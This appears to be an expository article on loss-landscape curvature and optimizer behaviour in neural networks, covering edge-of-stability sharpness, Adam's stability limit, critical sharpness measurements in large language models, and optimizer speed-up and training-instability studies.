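Suppose the loss along one direction is mu²/2, where m is the curvature and u is the distance from the minimum. The slope is mu, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate s changes u to

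(1 − sm) · u.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, each step of gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum. A curvature of 15 also halves it, but each step lands on the other side of the minimum. At a curvature of 22, each step lands on the other side and 1.2 times as far away, so the distance keeps growing. The distance shrinks only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 here. In a network with many directions, the one with the highest curvature reaches this limit first, so training should be stable only while that curvature, called the sharpness, is below the limit.

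*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sharpness of real networks tended to rise during training until it reached the limit of 2/s, then hovered at or just above it. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. When the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher limit. With steps so small that the limit never mattered, the sharpness of one image network rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. The researchers did not know why sharpness rises.

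The two-parameter network with loss (ab − 1)² shows how training can recover after the sharpness exceeds the limit. Its sharpness at a minimum is 2(a² + b²), and a learning rate of 0.05 puts the limit at 40. At a = 4.685 and b = 0.235, the loss is 0.01 and the sharpness is about 44. The output ab then swings further and further from its target of 1, and after 19 steps the loss is about 2.2. But these swings shrink a, which lowers the sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below 40, the swings die out, and training ends at a minimum with a sharpness of about 35. In a larger network, the sharpness would then start to rise again.

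### How the limit changes for Adam

Adam averages recent gradients, so swings to opposite sides partly cancel and the limit is higher. If β is the weight that the average gives to its previous value, the limit is

(2 + 2β) / ((1 − β) · s),

or 38/s at the usual β of 0.9. Adam's rescaling of each parameter's step has the same effect as rescaling the curvature. The relevant quantity is therefore the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after this rescaling. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that it settles near 38/s when Adam uses the whole dataset for every step.

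With Adam, the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, the resulting swings produce large gradients, and Adam then takes smaller steps. That can restore stability without moving the network to a flatter region. Plain gradient descent doesn't adjust its steps this way, so it can't stay where the sharpness is far above 2/s. At similar training speeds, Adam found much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. An argument that training avoids sharp solutions may therefore fail for the optimizers that developers use on language models, even if it holds for plain gradient descent.

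### Effects of width and batch size

The 2021 experiments also found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, under both standard and lazy scaling. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that with the maximal update parametrization, sharpness instead settles at a level that hardly depends on width. It also found that the learning rate transferred in the setups where the sharpness curves agreed across widths, but not in the others.

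Most of these experiments computed each gradient on the full training set, which is impractical for a language model. In tests with random batches on the image network ResNet-50 and a small translation transformer, the preconditioned sharpness came close to 38/s for large batches but stayed further below it for small ones. A different quantity may determine stability in that case. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary stochastic gradient descent operates near a limit on the curvature along each batch's gradient.

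### Critical sharpness in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Most studies of sharpness used networks of about 10 million parameters, according to Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*. Finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products, and fast attention software often doesn't support the second derivatives they need. They use a cheaper measure, critical sharpness:

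1. Take the update that the optimizer is about to make.
2. Try it with different learning rates, doubling or halving the rate until the loss after the step changes from lower than the current loss to higher, or the reverse.
3. Narrow down the crossover point by halving the interval about four times.
4. Divide 2 by the learning rate at the crossover.

This usually takes five or six forward passes, about as much arithmetic as two gradient evaluations. One of the Lanczos spectra for Pythia-1B took about 256 gradient evaluations.

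For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the curvatures, weighted by the square of the gradient in each direction, while sharpness is the largest curvature. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 and the gradient's components in those directions are 1 and 3, the critical sharpness is (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9 and the sharpness is 100. The two are equal only when the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature.

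Kalra and colleagues first compared the measures in transformers with about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted limit and then followed it as the learning rate changed. Critical sharpness showed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level.

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model from Ai2. It fell quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through a shorter second stage. The learning rate fell over the same period, which raised the limit, so a model at the edge of stability would show this pattern, but so would a model that stayed well below the limit. The measurements used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, which changes the limit, and the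 researchers had to reconstruct Adam's running averages. They describe the 7-billion-parameter result as evidence of rising sharpness, and they compared sharpness with the limit only in models of up to about 100 million parameters.

The OLMo-2 measurements also took more compute than the figure of five or six forward passes suggests. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 100 steps to rebuild the averages and then measured over another 100. That comes to roughly 10^18 operations, about as many as one estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for Pythia-6.9B.

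A variant of the measure finds how large a step the model can take along an update computed on one dataset before its loss on another dataset rises. It suggested that about 70% web text would allow the largest safe learning rate for further training on a mixture of web text and mathematics. In training runs of 1 billion tokens, about 60% web text gave the best balance between scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

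### Hessian spectra of the largest models

Researchers have computed rough Hessian spectra for much larger models. *HessFormer* reports one for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Granziol and Juarev report one for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. Both spectra come from only about ten Lanczos steps, and *HessFormer* did not repeat its measurement with other data or starting directions.

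OpenAI's model had very large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text, meaning that the loss curves steeply downwards in some directions. Granziol and Juarev suggest that the model had not memorized the text, but they call the plot only indicative because they don't know how OpenAI trained the model. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, so jumps in routing could have distorted the curvature estimates. A single spectrum measured after training can't show whether the model's sharpness followed the limit during training.

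Comparing Hessian spectra across model sizes also requires choosing a scaling convention, because the Hessian depends on how the weights are scaled. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) builds the CompleteP scaling rules into the Hessian so that each layer's contribution stays stable as models grow.

### Sharpness and performance on new data

According to a long-standing idea, flat solutions work better on new data because small changes to the loss surface affect them less. Ordinary sharpness is a poor test of this because it differs between encodings of the same solution. Adaptive sharpness measures disturbances relative to the size of each weight. In the two-parameter network, adaptive sharpness is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the limit of small disturbances.

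Even this improved measure failed in the tests by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*:

- Among 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, the flatter ones consistently did worse on unusual kinds of images.
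- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, although errors on one test ranged from 45% to 95%.

Most earlier support for the idea that sharpness predicts test error came from convolutional networks (an older design for images) and small datasets, but model size alone doesn't explain the failure. The researchers also trained 200 small convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Sharpness predicted test error well among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across different augmentations. It failed for the transformers even when the augmentation was the same. Sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, which can help or hurt performance depending on the task.

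The large models in this study have roughly 100 million parameters each, so the study provides no direct evidence about frontier models. It also doesn't refute singular learning theory, because sharpness, unlike the LLC, measures curvature only in the steepest direction.

### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Another proposed measure of quality needs no data. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) multiplied each weight matrix by its transpose and examined the eigenvalues. For a matrix of independent random weights, these follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. In modern trained networks, they found far more large eigenvalues than this law predicts, with a distribution close to a power law. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), they speculated that all large, well-trained networks have this property. They later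 used the power-law exponent to predict which pretrained networks are more accurate. Their tests ranged from a miniature image network to language models as large as GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) objects that such measures can change when the weights change but the network's function does not. In a ReLU network, for example, rescaling the weights around individual neurons can change the eigenvalues of both matrices but not the outputs. Training may avoid such extreme rescalings, so the exponents could still be useful for comparing similar models, but they do not measure a property of the function alone.

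### Optimizer speed-ups in larger models

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, tuning each one separately. It defined the speed-up as how many times as much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best speed-up fell from about 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Researchers often report that new optimizers train small language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, but many earlier claims relied on a poorly tuned baseline. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

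One of the best alternatives to AdamW was Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the largest model the researchers trained had only 1.2 billion.

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a speed-up of about 1.4 times at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They scaled the learning rate by the maximal update rule and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With standard scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew. They suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain much of the disagreement between studies. Wen and colleagues had predicted their settings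 at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. Small errors matter because, by Qiu and colleagues' estimate, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

Tuning can reverse how a result changes with model size. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared two forms of weight decay for Muon in models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. As the models grew, the newer form's advantage shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte when both forms shared settings, but increased from 0.0036 to 0.0051 when each was tuned separately.

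The developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all trained their models with Muon, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so the prediction that Muon falls behind at 7 billion looks doubtful, though none of these runs is a controlled comparison. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a controlled comparison with AdamW on image- or video-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at all four sizes for the same number of steps, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time.

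### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two training failures in small transformers by raising the learning rate. Both failures had seemed to appear only in large models.

The first is the growth of attention logits, the scores that determine how much attention each earlier token gets. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 get 73% and 27% of the attention, but with scores of 10 and 0, the first gets more than 99.99%. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights that produce both quadruples the score. As the weights grow, attention can collapse onto single tokens and training can fail. Developers had seen this in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.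 Normalizing the queries and keys prevented it there and worked equally well in the small models.

In the second failure, the output logits drift. These are the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't prevent them from drifting together. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative late in training and the loss diverged. A small penalty on the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, fixed the problem.

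A small model trained only at its best learning rate would have shown neither failure, so Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate a thousandfold and measured how much the final loss worsened. Larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, and adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than adding width. The maximal update rule kept the best learning rate roughly the same across sizes, but it did not reduce the models' sensitivity to other rates or remove the need to normalize queries and keys.

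They also tracked attention logits during training, and every run whose largest logit exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01 without the normalization. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

The same approach revealed a less familiar problem with Adam, which adds a tiny constant, usually 10^(−8), to the gradient size it divides by. Typical gradients shrank towards this constant as models and learning rates grew, which would make Adam's steps too small. Lowering the constant to 10^(−15) improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate.

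These experiments cover slow divergence but not sudden spikes in the loss. Wortsman and colleagues cite the edge of stability as a possible explanation for the spikes, which can occur when sharpness rises past Adam's stability limit. Testing that explanation in a frontier model would require measuring curvature during the original run, with the developer's own batches and optimizer state.
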